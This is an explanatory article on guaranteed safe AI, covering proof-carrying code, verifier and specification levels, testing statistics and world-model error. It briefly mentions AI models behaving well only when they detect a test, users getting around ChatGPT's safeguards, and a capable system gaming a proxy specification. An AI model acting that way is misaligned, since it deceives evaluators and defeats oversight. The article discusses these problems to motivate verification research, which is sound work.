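# Guaranteed safe AI and mechanistic interpretability: how physicists and machine-learning researchers try to prove AI systems safe

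## The two research programmes and how they came together

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of research programmes that aim to give AI systems a mathematical guarantee of safety, not only a record of passed tests. Mechanistic interpretability is the reverse engineering of a trained neural network into an algorithm that people can understand and check. The two developed separately. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposed combining them by training a neural network to do something, working out what it has learned, writing that as ordinary software, and proving the software safe before anyone runs it. Max Tegmark, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Steve Omohundro, founder of the start-up Beneficial AI Research, are both physicists. One open question in the field is how far the methods physicists use on natural systems carry over to artificial ones.

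### What a network is, and why its weights do not explain themselves

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, the weights. The input is a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies that list by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to every sum; the resulting numbers, the activations, are the input of the next layer. A common rule, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Here is a complete network with two inputs and two neurons (units that each compute one activation) in the middle:

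$$f(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$$

For the input (1, 0), the first neuron gives 1, the second gives 0, and the output is 1. For (1, 1), both neurons give 0. So on pairs of bits, the output is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same.

Engineers set the weights of a large network by gradient descent rather than by hand. They start from random values, measure the error (the "loss") on a set of examples, use calculus to find which way to move each weight to reduce the loss, move all the weights a little in that direction, and repeat. For example, take a network with a single weight $w$ and output $wx$, and one training example, $x=2$ with the right answer 6. The loss is $(2w-6)^2$. At $w=0$ its slope is −24, so raising $w$ lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.05, the first step takes $w$ to 1.2, the second to 1.92, and later steps approach 3.

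The networks behind chatbots are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by a list of numbers. Some of a transformer's layers are of the kind just described and process each token separately. Attention layers sit between them and move information from one token to another. For a receiving token $i$ and a sending token $j$, an attention layer computes a "query" $q_i$, a "key" $k_j$ and a "value" $v_j$, each a list of numbers. It multiplies the query and key to get a score, converts the scores into shares $a_{ij}$ that add up to 1, and passes on the weighted sum $\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$. In "The capital of France is", the last token might take a share of 0.7 from "France" and 0.2 from "capital", and later layers can then use this information to produce "Paris".

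All of these numbers are open to inspection, and that helps much less than one would expect. Compare the small network above with this one:

$$g(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$$

On all four pairs of bits, $g$ gives the same answers as $f$, with quite different weights. Either network could also be rescaled, since multiplying everything that enters a neuron by ten and dividing what leaves it by ten keeps every output the same. Gradient descent does not favour any of these versions as long as the loss is equally low. The difference between $f$ and $g$ can matter, because for the input (0.5, 0.5) $f$ outputs 0 and $g$ outputs 1, which testing only on bits would never reveal.

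### Reading a network and proving things about one

In his talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, one of the field's best-known researchers, says its core hypothesis is that models learn algorithms people could understand, because such structure helps them predict the next token, but that training does not reward making those algorithms legible. He compares the work to recovering source code from the machine instructions of a compiled program. For $f$, the recovered source would be "subtract one input from the other and drop the sign". Such a reading should predict how the network responds to interventions. If this one is right, forcing the first neuron to zero should make the output 0 whenever $x_1$ is the larger input and change nothing otherwise. These interventions matter because, as Nanda also warns, researchers easily trick themselves into believing a pretty story about a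 model.

Formal verification, the older discipline, means proving with machine-checkable mathematics that a program or design meets a stated specification. Suppose the specification for the toy networks is "whenever the two inputs are equal, the output is 0". Both networks pass every test on bits. $f$ also has a one-line proof that covers infinitely many inputs: if $x_1=x_2$, both differences are zero, and ReLU of zero is zero. No proof exists for $g$, because (0.5, 0.5) is a counterexample. Tegmark and Omohundro likewise point out that the safety evaluations AI companies run can reveal problems but cannot establish that there are none.

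Real programs need far longer proofs. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the programmer often has to supply hints such as loop invariants (statements that stay true each time the program goes round a loop). People have written and verified a whole operating-system kernel, seL4, but it took enormous effort, and that kind of effort is the main reason formal verification has stayed a speciality.

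Tegmark and Omohundro are hopeful because a proof is easier to check than to find. A formal proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length, so finding a valid one can be very hard. Checking one only requires going through it line by line. In Metamath, a language for computer-checked mathematics, checking is extremely simple because a proof must contain every step, and each step may only apply an axiom or an earlier theorem by substituting expressions for variables. A checker therefore makes no inferences of its own and only has to make the substitutions and compare the results. The programmer Raph Levien wrote one in about 300 lines of Python, the figure that Tegmark and Omohundro cite. Five independently written checkers in five programming languages routinely check Metamath's main library of more than 40,000 proofs, so a false theorem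 would get through only if all five had the same bug.

It doesn't matter how large, strange or untrustworthy the prover is, as long as the checker is small and people understand it. Under the proposal, an AI may write both the code and the proof, but never the checker. Tegmark (2023), in a December talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, compared this to finding a needle in a haystack, since anyone can confirm that it is a needle, no matter who found it.

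Finding a proof still requires a search. Tegmark and Omohundro expect machine learning to do for proofs what it did for chess and Go, which also involve searching exponentially large spaces. They also propose breaking proofs into parts. If a proof of length $2n$ splits into two halves that can be searched for separately, the search shrinks from $2^{2n}$ candidates to $2^n+2^n$; for $n=20$ that is about two million instead of a trillion. This requires guessing the right halfway point, but good programmers tend to have an informal argument for why their code works, which could supply it. By 2022 a system from Meta could prove 82.6% of a set of Metamath theorems held out from its training. Those were theorems of mathematics, though, and there was not yet a comparable library of verified software on which to train a prover. The paper lists building one among its challenges.

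### From a talk in 2018 to a paper in 2023

Tegmark came to AI from cosmology. He dates the approach to "Intelligible Intelligence", a plenary talk he gave in July 2018 at IJCAI, a large AI conference. A two-year grant of the same name began that month. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's description of the grant already includes both halves of the later programme. It describes an algorithm that turns neural networks into the simplest possible traditional code, which either people can read or "traditional formal software verification tools can analyze". One planned use was on programs that compute risk scores for probation decisions.

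Tegmark explained the idea further in an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2022) published as episode 133 of *The 80,000 Hours Podcast*. In his example, the young Galileo could catch an apple because a neural network in his head had learned how apples fly. Later Galileo noticed that everything thrown follows a parabola, and wrote down an equation that he could explain to colleagues. Engineers now program equations like his into rockets and can verify in advance what the rocket will do. Tegmark wants AI to go through the same two stages, first a black box that learns and then a transparent system that contains what it learned. His favourite result at the time was a program that took tables of numbers generated from 100 equations in Richard Feynman's physics lectures and recovered all 100 formulas. In about an hour, it also found the ellipse that had taken Johannes Kepler four years to find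 in the planetary data. Tegmark called the result a tiny step. Textbook physics is also a relatively easy test, because a short formula was already known to exist in every case.

Omohundro, by contrast, focused more on proofs as guardrails than on the insides of networks, and had written in 2013 about how to keep autonomous technology safe. The two programmes came together at a conference on mechanistic interpretability at MIT on 6 and 7 May 2023 (MIT, *Artificial Neuroscience Conference Registration*). Omohundro (2023) argued there, in *Provably Safe AGI*, that existing alignment methods are too "soft" to give hard guarantees against an adversary. The joint paper followed in September.

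Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal centers on proof-carrying code, which is software delivered with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. The computer scientist George Necula introduced the idea in the 1990s for modest properties, such as a program never confusing one type of data with another. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks, and to build hardware that runs only code that comes with a valid proof. They divide the work into four tasks: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, producing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. For many jobs, machine learning already discovers algorithms better than people can. They think people should keep control of the specification, with help from AI, and they call producing the code and the proof the really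 hard steps.

### Diagnose, improve, guarantee

Interpretability becomes relevant at the third task. Tegmark and Omohundro describe three ambitions for it: to diagnose whether a network is trustworthy, to improve its trustworthiness, and to guarantee it. Diagnosing a fault, such as a hidden bias in a risk score, requires understanding the part of the network where the fault lies, and repairing it requires little more. A guarantee requires much more because it has to cover everything the network could do. Tegmark and Omohundro think it will be possible only when interpretability tools can convert what the network has learned into verified code.

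They expect a network to keep its abilities through such a conversion because, they argue, neural networks owe their power to how well they learn. Networks are differentiable, meaning that a small change in a weight makes a small, calculable change in the output, so training can calculate at each step how to adjust the weights. A search through all possible Python programs has no such guidance, because changing one character usually breaks the program. Once training is over, however, the network is just one of many ways to do a great many multiplications in parallel. They conclude that the learned algorithm could run as ordinary code with no loss of performance, and possibly some gain, since conventional methods still outperform networks at a few basic tasks, such as interpolating between data points in a small number of dimensions.

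The first half of this argument is convincing, but the second half seems to need an extra premise, that what the network learned has a description much shorter and tidier than the network itself. A trained network is already ordinary code in a trivial sense, a few pages of matrix multiplication plus an immense table of weights, and that version is no easier to verify. Tegmark's partial reply is that most of the trillion or so parameters of a large language model store facts, not algorithms, so one could move the facts into a database and prove things about the small remainder. Whether the remainder is small is an empirical question. Tegmark and Omohundro also write that they want to replace networks because the insides of language models look far too messy for easy formal verification, but anyone extracting the code has to work through the same mess.

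They see two ways to get the code. A language model could write it directly, by a sort of introspection, much as Galileo wrote down his parabola. The worry is that only humans do this well so far, and a machine that could put all its knowledge into code might already be the AGI that the code was supposed to make safe. Or a second AI could study the first one's weights and activations, which amounts to automated mechanistic interpretability. Tegmark's December talk included a toy example of this, the addition of binary numbers.

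### What physicists bring, and who else does the work

Physicists are used to studying systems with too many parts to follow one by one, and their methods suit neural networks fairly well. They often start with a simple system, as they did with hydrogen in atomic physics. In interpretability, the equivalent is a network trained on one small task, such as addition, which a researcher can hope to understand completely.

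Another is to look for symmetries. Adding the same number to both inputs of $f$ does not change the output. Any function with that property depends only on the difference $x_1-x_2$, so a problem in two variables becomes a problem in one, without anyone looking at the weights. The function $g$ fails this test at once. *Max Tegmark*, his profile at the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit he co-founded, lists hidden symmetries, conserved quantities, modular structure and symbolic formulas among the things his group has taught computers to discover. A thousand trials can only suggest a symmetry, which must still be proved.

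Physicists also bring the idea of a phase transition, an abrupt change of a whole system, such as water freezing. Some of them see one in grokking, a network's late and often sudden move from memorising its training examples to solving unseen ones. Physicists know how to find laws for large systems as well. Gas pressure follows a simple law although no one tracks the molecules, and a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as the model grows. Such laws describe typical behaviour, so the physicist's training helps less with safety guarantees, which concern the worst input an adversary can find.

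Tegmark's group at MIT is the most closely tied to the programme of proofs. Hidenori Tanaka, a speaker at the New England workshop NEMI (2024), studies how transformers combine skills on synthetic tasks he can fully control. Surya Ganguli's group at Stanford and Lenka Zdeborová's at EPFL in Lausanne use statistical physics to analyse how networks learn. Simplex, a research organisation that the physicist Paul Riechers co-founded, looks inside transformers for geometric structures expected from a theory of optimal prediction.

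Many of the central contributors are not physicists. Computer scientists and mathematicians built formal verification, and they also do much of the work in interpretability. Tegmark was one of six organisers of ICML's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* in 2024, alongside researchers in machine learning and natural-language processing. Most interpretability research does not aim at proofs. In the month of the MIT conference, the AI company Anthropic shared early notes in its *Circuits Updates* (2023) on using dictionary learning to separate the overlapping features (properties of the input that a network represents internally) in a model's activations. This work can be useful without a theorem. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists the benefits as understanding, control and alignment. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai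 and colleagues hope for "greater assurance", a much weaker goal than a guarantee, about how AI systems behave.

Some people doubted even the lesser aims. In the forum debate *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, held when the first dictionary-learning results were new, one participant objected that existing explanations failed to account for much of a model's performance. That may be tolerable for diagnosis, but it nearly rules out the third ambition, because code written from an explanation will lack whatever the explanation leaves out.

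To guarantee that an AI system is safe, researchers first need a precise definition of what counts as safe and a mathematical description of the world in which the system will act. The direct approach is then to try to verify the trained network unchanged. If the network is too large for that, they can try to find out how it works, starting with small networks before moving to language models, and use what they find to shorten the proof. Or they can replace the network instead of proving anything about it, either with readable code that captures what it learned or with software that an AI writes together with its proof.

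## What guaranteed safe AI sets out to prove

In May 2024 seventeen researchers, including Tegmark and Omohundro, gave several separate programmes a common name and definition. At the AI summit at Bletchley Park the year before, four of them had noticed how similar their plans were. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines a system as guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the outside world. The specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a guarantee, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

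The definition also sets conditions on the parts. The specification should encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The guarantee may be a proof, a probability bound or something comparable. The world model has to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, should err on the side of allowing too many possible outcomes.

### A water tank

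A water tank controller is about the smallest example with all the parts. The tank holds 10 units. Once a minute, the controller reads the level and either opens or closes the inlet. In the world model, the sensor is always right, and each minute the level rises by 1 or 2 units if the inlet is open and falls by 1 (unless the tank is empty) if it is closed. The specification is that the level never exceeds 10. The controller opens the inlet when the reading is 8 or less and closes it otherwise.

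The proof has two cases. If the level is 8 or less, it is at most 10 after a minute with the inlet open. If the level is 9 or 10, it is lower after a minute with the inlet closed. So a tank that starts at 10 or below never goes above 10, however long the controller runs.

Without the world model, one could still prove that the controller closes the inlet at every reading of 9 or more, which is a relation between its inputs and outputs. But no proof about the controller alone can show whether the tank overflows, because that also depends on the pipes, the valve and the sensor. A chatbot raises the same problem on a larger scale. Someone might prove that it never outputs a certain string of words, but whether its advice harms the person who follows it depends on facts outside the network.

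A world model can describe only part of the world. For an AI that translates programs from C into Rust, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a world model that contains only the constraints on the program's inputs and a list of what an attacker can and cannot do. The AI can remain a black box as long as the verifier can establish that each of its outputs meets the specification. The definition therefore doesn't include interpretability, which becomes important when the verifier has to check the network itself.

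### The definition in symbols

An appendix to the paper gives a formal version. Let $A$ be the set of actions, $S$ the set of states of the world and $O$ the set of observations. Write $\Delta(X)$ for the probability distributions over $X$, and $\mathcal P(X)$ for the sets one can form from elements of $X$. The AI system is a policy, a rule that turns any history of observations and actions into a distribution over the next action:

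$$\pi:(O\times A)^*\times O\to\Delta(A)$$

The world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of distributions over the next state and observation:

$$m:S\times A\to\mathcal P(\Delta(O\times S))$$

It returns a set because the modeller may not know how likely each outcome is. The tank model doesn't assign probabilities to a rise of 1 or 2 units, so a proof has to cover both.

The specification $\psi$ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every pair of policy and world model. For the tank, this number could be the lowest probability, across everything the model allows, that the tank never overflows. The verifier $V_\psi$ computes or estimates the number and returns a set of possible values. The system counts as guaranteed safe if $V_\psi(\pi,m)$ lies within some permissible range, for example between 0.999999 and 1. For the tank controller, the number is exactly 1.

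The formal definition doesn't require the verifier's answer to contain the true value of $\psi$, so a verifier that guessed would satisfy it. It also allows verifiers that never finish but keep improving their estimates. (As printed, the set of possible values grows over time instead of shrinking, which is presumably a mistake.) The usefulness of a guarantee therefore depends heavily on the verifier, and Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers on a separate scale.

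| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A standard set of tests, comparable across systems |
| 3 | Test templates with randomly chosen details, for wider coverage |
| 4 | Black-box fuzzing: a tool that adapts its inputs to the system's responses to provoke a failure |
| 5 | White-box fuzzing: the same, with access to the system's internal states |
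| 6 | Probabilistic inference that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
| 7 | Levels 5 and 6 combined, for example starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | Level 7 plus a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A sound bound: the true probability of failure is never above the stated figure |
| 10 | Level 9 with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

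They put the threshold for a strong guarantee at level 8. Suppose a system has $10^{12}$ possible inputs, and a tool has checked a tenth of them without finding a failure. At level 7, the current estimate is that nothing fails, and the tool would eventually check every input, but nobody knows how far it has got. At level 8, the developer knows that nine-tenths of the inputs are still unchecked. At level 9, the developer has an upper bound on the probability of failure, say one in a million, though the true probability may be far lower. A proof that failure is impossible (relative to the world model) is a level 9 guarantee with an upper bound of zero.

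The definition is more lenient than the threshold because it allows an "asymptotic guarantee", an estimate that becomes right in the limit, which is all that levels 6 and 7 provide. Such an estimate can be badly wrong when someone has to decide whether to switch the system on, so the stricter reading seems more useful. Level 10 requires more than a formal proof needs, because nobody has to understand the proof if the program that checks it is small and trustworthy.

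### What testing can establish

Testing can also support quantitative claims, at a cost that is easy to calculate. If a system fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, it gets through all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that $p$ is below one in a million, a tester needs enough trials that a system with $p=10^{-6}$ would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

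$$(1-10^{-6})^n\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-10^{-6})}\approx 3\text{ million}$$

A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million trials. Supporting a claim of a one-in-a-billion failure rate takes three billion trials without any failure.

Dalrymple and colleagues are less rigorous in their own example. They write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average would still have about a 37% chance of driving that far without a failure. Three million miles without an intervention would support the claim reasonably well.

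More trials do not help if the conditions change. Dalrymple and colleagues note that other drivers may start to drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them. The miles already driven safely would then be evidence only about the earlier conditions. An AI model might also behave well only when it detects a test, and current models can often detect one.

Adversaries are a further problem, because they choose the inputs. A system that fails on one input in $10^{12}$ would pass three million random trials with a probability of about 99.9997%, but an attacker who knew the bad input could make it fail every time. Someone could also plant such an input and use cryptographic methods to hide it from testers. Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though it had gone through months of evaluation.

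One approach between testing a whole system and proving things about it is to test the parts and calculate the failure rate of the whole. Suppose a car has two obstacle detectors that fail independently, each missing one obstacle in a thousand. Both will miss the same obstacle one time in a million. Establishing the rate for each detector takes about 3,000 trials without a miss, while establishing the combined rate directly would take about three million. The calculation holds only if the failures are independent, which is doubtful for two networks trained on similar data. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that mechanistic interpretability might allow similar calculations inside a single network, by separating it into parts with known failure rates.

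They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for quantitative theory in general. But engineers made bridges safer without machine-checked proofs, so the example supports the wider demand for a quantitative safety case better than it supports level 9.

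### What happens when the model is wrong

The proof about the tank holds for the tank in the world model. If the real sensor sometimes reads too low, it can report a level of 8 when the true level is 9. The controller then opens the inlet, and the level can reach 11 even though the proof contains no mistake. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that real verified systems have failed in this way when attackers exploited physical properties of the hardware. In the "Rowhammer" attack, repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip flips bits in neighbouring rows, which a model of ideal memory rules out.

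A footnote in their paper shows how to carry such doubts over into the guarantee. Suppose that at each step, given that the model has been right so far, it is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. It is then right at the first step with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, right at the first two steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^2$, and so on. Whenever it is right throughout, the proved property holds, so

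$$P(\text{property holds for } n \text{ steps})\ \ge\ (1-\varepsilon)^n\ \approx\ e^{-n\varepsilon}$$

Over a million steps, the result is about 0.37 for $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ and 0.999 for $\varepsilon=10^{-9}$. The tank controller would need almost two years to reach a million steps, but a controller that acts ten times a second would need only 28 hours.

The 0.37 is a lower limit, and the actual figure may be higher because many errors in a model are harmless. For example, a sensor that reads too high never makes the tank overflow. But the proof and $\varepsilon$ alone don't justify claiming more than 0.37.

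If the figure for $\varepsilon$ has to come from trials, the earlier calculation applies again, and establishing an error rate of one in a billion takes about three billion comparisons between the model and reality without a discrepancy. Much of the testing is therefore still needed, but on the model instead of the system. This can still be worthwhile, because one well-tested model can be used for many systems. The modeller can also make weaker assumptions. If the tank model lets the sensor be off by one in either direction, the controller has to close the inlet at readings of 8 and the tank runs a little emptier, but the most common sensor error no longer breaks the guarantee.

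Errors may also come in clusters. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of AI systems that plan with learned world models, Yu (2026) warns that errors in observations, memory or dynamics can propagate into unsafe decisions and persist through later updates. A sensor might be accurate for a year, then drift and be wrong every minute. The formula allows for this only if $\varepsilon$ is small at every step given everything that came before, and a long record of accuracy does not prove that it is.

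Dalrymple and colleagues therefore propose that engineers monitor the system while it runs and hand control to a simpler backup when observations contradict the model. They also propose deploying the system for a limited period and verifying it again before the next. With $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, the lower limit on the probability of staying safe is 0.999 for a period of 1,000 steps. But over a thousand consecutive periods, the limit falls back to 0.37 unless the reviews between them catch errors in the model.

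Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had given feedback on the paper, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework leaves the problem unsolved and has "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong. The paper answers that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so a regulator can dispute them. That seems right, and it is an advantage over leaving assumptions implicit in a test set. But explicit assumptions can still be false, and the calculation above shows how accurate they have to be. Hatfield-Dodds is right that most of the work lies in showing that the world model matches the world.

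### Different things to prove

The programmes that Dalrymple and colleagues group together differ in what they try to prove. Tegmark and Omohundro want machines to enforce proofs about code. Their proof-carrying code would run on provably compliant hardware, meaning devices governed by "provable contracts". A provable contract is a formal rule that secure hardware checks before the device acts. The check may involve a cryptographic signature, a proof about a program, or a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Provable meta-contracts would set the rules for changing the contracts, such as a voting procedure.

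Tegmark and Omohundro apply this to a hypothetical terrorist group that uses AGI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. With contracts at every stage, the design software would not output a sequence without a proof that it is harmless, the synthesis machine would not make a sequence without that proof, and the drones would not take off. Tegmark and Omohundro would apply such contracts first to nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then to AI chips and the factories that make them. A chip might need a steady supply of expiring cryptographic tokens to keep running, so a regulator could stop it by withholding them.

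Some specifications are easy to write, such as "Nobody gains access to this computer without valid credentials". Tegmark and Omohundro expect large benefits from such cases long before anyone can formalise "don't harm humans". Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless is much harder because it requires a model of biology.

A device that detects tampering could erase its cryptographic keys, but Tegmark and Omohundro list tamper detection among the unsolved problems. They would like a proof that the device detects every physically possible attack. They cite a chip in which researchers hid a capacitor that opens a back door once a rare instruction has charged it. The scheme also requires a global standard, because a contract on one chip doesn't constrain chips that lack one.

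Sanjit Seshia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, starts from the whole system. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe his approach, engineers can sometimes define safety for a complete system even when they cannot define it for the parts. For example, "the car never comes within a metre of a person" is a statement about positions and distances, which an engineer can try to prove for the car as a whole, given some abstract description of how its vision network behaves. The vision network can't be proved correct on its own, because no one has a formal definition of which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian.

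Stuart Russell, also at Berkeley, calls his version provably beneficial AI. A well-known model of it is a game between a person and a machine with the same goal, which only the person knows. To do well, the machine has to learn from what the person does and respond to corrections. The aim is to prove that the machine's behaviour benefits the person, so the world model must include how people act on their preferences. These versions overlap in practice, since Russell has also argued for proof-carrying code, and Seshia's system-level view could apply to a machine built on Russell's principles. Guaranteed safe AI also includes Yoshua Bengio's proposal to reason over many possible theories of the world, and Dalrymple's programme at the British research agency ARIA.

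### Is proof the only path?

Tegmark and Omohundro make the stronger claim that provable safety is the only path to controllable AGI. They base it on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every mathematical structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since even the largest computers have a finite number of states, they argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. A powerful enough AGI may find that way, and a malicious one will use it.

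If a finite machine is completely described, any true safety property of it can be proved by listing every state the machine can reach and checking each one. But the list can be too long to write down. One kilobyte of memory has $2^{8192}$ possible states, or about $10^{2466}$, while the observable universe has around $10^{80}$ atoms. A far shorter proof often exists, like the two cases that covered the tank for all time, but Gödel's completeness theorem does not guarantee one. An engineer who searches for a proof and fails therefore can't conclude that the system violates the property, because the property may be true but have no proof short enough to write down.

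Attackers have an advantage because a successful attack can be a single short sequence of inputs, while there may be no short proof that no attack exists. Whether short proofs of this kind always exist is an open problem in complexity theory, known as NP versus coNP, and most specialists expect that they don't.

A proof can also be missing because the description is incomplete. If the description of the tank omits the maximum inflow, nobody can prove that the tank won't overflow. Gödel's completeness theorem then implies that the tank overflows in some mathematical structure that fits the description, though the real tank may not behave that way.

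So "the only path" is an overstatement, but a weaker argument holds. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that an adversary can manipulate beliefs and fake evidence of safety, but cannot produce a valid proof of a false theorem. It could be prudent to run dangerous machines only if they come with a proof of safety, and to redesign the others until they do. This rule would also forbid some systems that are safe but unproven.

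The same reasoning limits what a later impossibility result shows. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that no fixed, finite verifier, however much computing power it has, can certify every case that complies with a policy once the cases become complex enough. This result concerns an unlimited range of cases, so it does not contradict the exhaustive list for one finite machine. People can also still choose to run only verified systems, because they need to certify only the systems they want to use, not every possible safe system.

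Tegmark and Omohundro took a more modest position in 2024, when they joined Dalrymple and others in writing that their framework "may not be the only route" to quantitative guarantees. The alternative they describe is close to the 2023 plan of extracting readable code from a network, and it would involve proving things about the extracted policy itself, without a separate world model. That might be easier where nobody can build a good world model. It might also be harder, because a skilled policy can be much more complex than the world it acts in. A program that plays chess well, for example, is much longer than the rules of chess, which fit on a page. Their own case for world models also applies here, because a proof about the policy alone covers only what the system outputs. Unless the extracted policy contains a usable description of the world, someone would have to add one to prove anything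 about outcomes.

Other critics doubt the timetable more than the logic. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that engineers have known the practical limits of formal verification for decades, and that strong guarantees against major AI threats are very unlikely in the near term. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) included "guaranteed safety by design" among the research programmes it recommended, but warned that world models with formal guarantees remain hard to construct. According to the 2026 edition, the methods could support high-confidence assurances for some AI systems if they succeed, but they are neither common nor practical for frontier systems, the most capable models of the day. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark all sat on the steering committee, so hostility to the approach is unlikely to explain this assessment.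 The 2026 edition also mentions nearer targets, namely the code that AI systems write, the ordinary software around a model, and the measures that contain it.

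## Writing the safety specification and modelling the world

A verifier can only check a system against a written specification and world model. A few sentences were enough for both in the case of the water tank, but nobody knows how to write either in full for a chatbot or a household robot. Engineers therefore have to choose how much to make precise and how much to leave to human judgement or a trained network. Dalrymple and colleagues sort these choices into levels, ranked by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. The ranking doesn't account for the likelihood of success, and the highest levels are mostly the hardest to achieve.

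### Levels of specification

| Level | What serves as the specification | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | There is nothing to verify |
| 1 | The verdict of a pool of human judges | Judges see only a sample of the behaviour, and a system can fool them |
| 2 | A rule in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | Nobody can check in advance how the AI will read the rule in a new case |
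| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | The rules don't cover other kinds of harm |
| 4 | Formal logic at the top, with neural networks to recognise human concepts such as "pedestrian" | The networks can misclassify what they see |
| 5 | Formal rules assembled from parts that an AI writes and people audit | Auditors can miss a mistake, or fail to foresee how the parts combine |
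| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety properties | The work is very hard, and any gap remains open to exploitation |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in every context | Nobody knows how to write it, and people want different things |

Most research on AI safety expresses the desired behaviour as a reward function, which gives each outcome a score for the AI to maximise. A specification can express more, such as a requirement that an alarm sound within two seconds with a probability of at least 0.999, or a comparison between what happens and what would have happened if the machine had done nothing. It must also be possible to satisfy the specification completely. A tank controller that earns a point for every unit of water can always score higher by storing more, but one that only has to keep the level between 3 and 10 gains nothing by adding water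 when the level is already in that range. Dalrymple and colleagues want this limit because it removes the pressure to keep optimising.

Safety specifications can run into Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Because the harm happens outside the network, an engineer might use a proxy, such as a list of forbidden topics. The proxy may track harm well in ordinary conversations but fail badly when a capable system searches for replies that satisfy it. The engineer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but that requires a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network.

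Engineers can also try to learn the specification from human behaviour, but most data fit many reward functions equally well, even if the data are unlimited. If someone always chooses tea over coffee, their choices fit a reward of 1 for tea and 0 for coffee, but they also fit a reward of 100 for tea and 0 for coffee. These rewards imply different answers about how large a risk of scalding the person would accept to get the tea, and more observations of choices between tea and coffee cannot show which answer is right.

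Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI systems help by proposing specifications, criticising them, and looking for cases where two candidates differ. For a household robot, one candidate might be "never come within a metre of a person" and another "never push a person over". An AI could point out that the first rule forbids the robot from helping its owner out of a chair, which may be a task it was bought for, but a person would still have to decide which rule to keep.

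Rules can also conflict, for example when a car has to cross a solid line to avoid a child. The paper therefore proposes a "rulebook" for self-driving cars, a set of formal rules with an order of priority. It also proposes a smaller core specification that a backup system follows when the car leaves the conditions its designers modelled.

### Levels of world model

The levels for world models use the idea of a causal model, which describes what causes what, and with what probability. An engineer can use such a model to predict the effects of an action, including one nobody has tried.

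| Level | What serves as the world model | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing explicit: the assumptions are hidden in the training data and the code | Nobody can inspect or dispute the assumptions |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | It can be confidently wrong in new situations |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested by whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have proposed | The test covers only theories people already have |
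| 3 | Causal models that human experts have audited in full | Experts can audit only so much, and share the gaps in their field |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics | The computation is immense |
| 5 | Nothing, because the specification has to hold in every possible world | Few useful statements about outcomes hold in every possible world |

A sound abstraction is a simplified model that allows everything the detailed system can do. Suppose the water in the real tank rises by between 1 and 2 units a minute with the inlet open, while the model and the sensor use only whole units and always round up. A real level of 6.4 counts as 7. After a rise of 1.3 the real level is 7.7, which counts as 8, and after a rise of 1.8 it is 8.2, which counts as 9. The rounded level always goes up by 1 or 2 each minute, and the model allows both. Since the real level is never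 above the rounded one, a proof that the rounded level never exceeds 10 also holds for the water. Rounding down would be unsound, because a real level of 10.9 would count as 10.

The most ambitious version would build the world model up from fundamental physics. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that current theories, though incomplete, are accurate enough wherever AI systems are likely to operate, and that the specification can require the systems to stay within that range. To keep the computation manageable, engineers would stack approximations, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as molecules, molecules as atoms and so on, and they would need a separate proof for each step.

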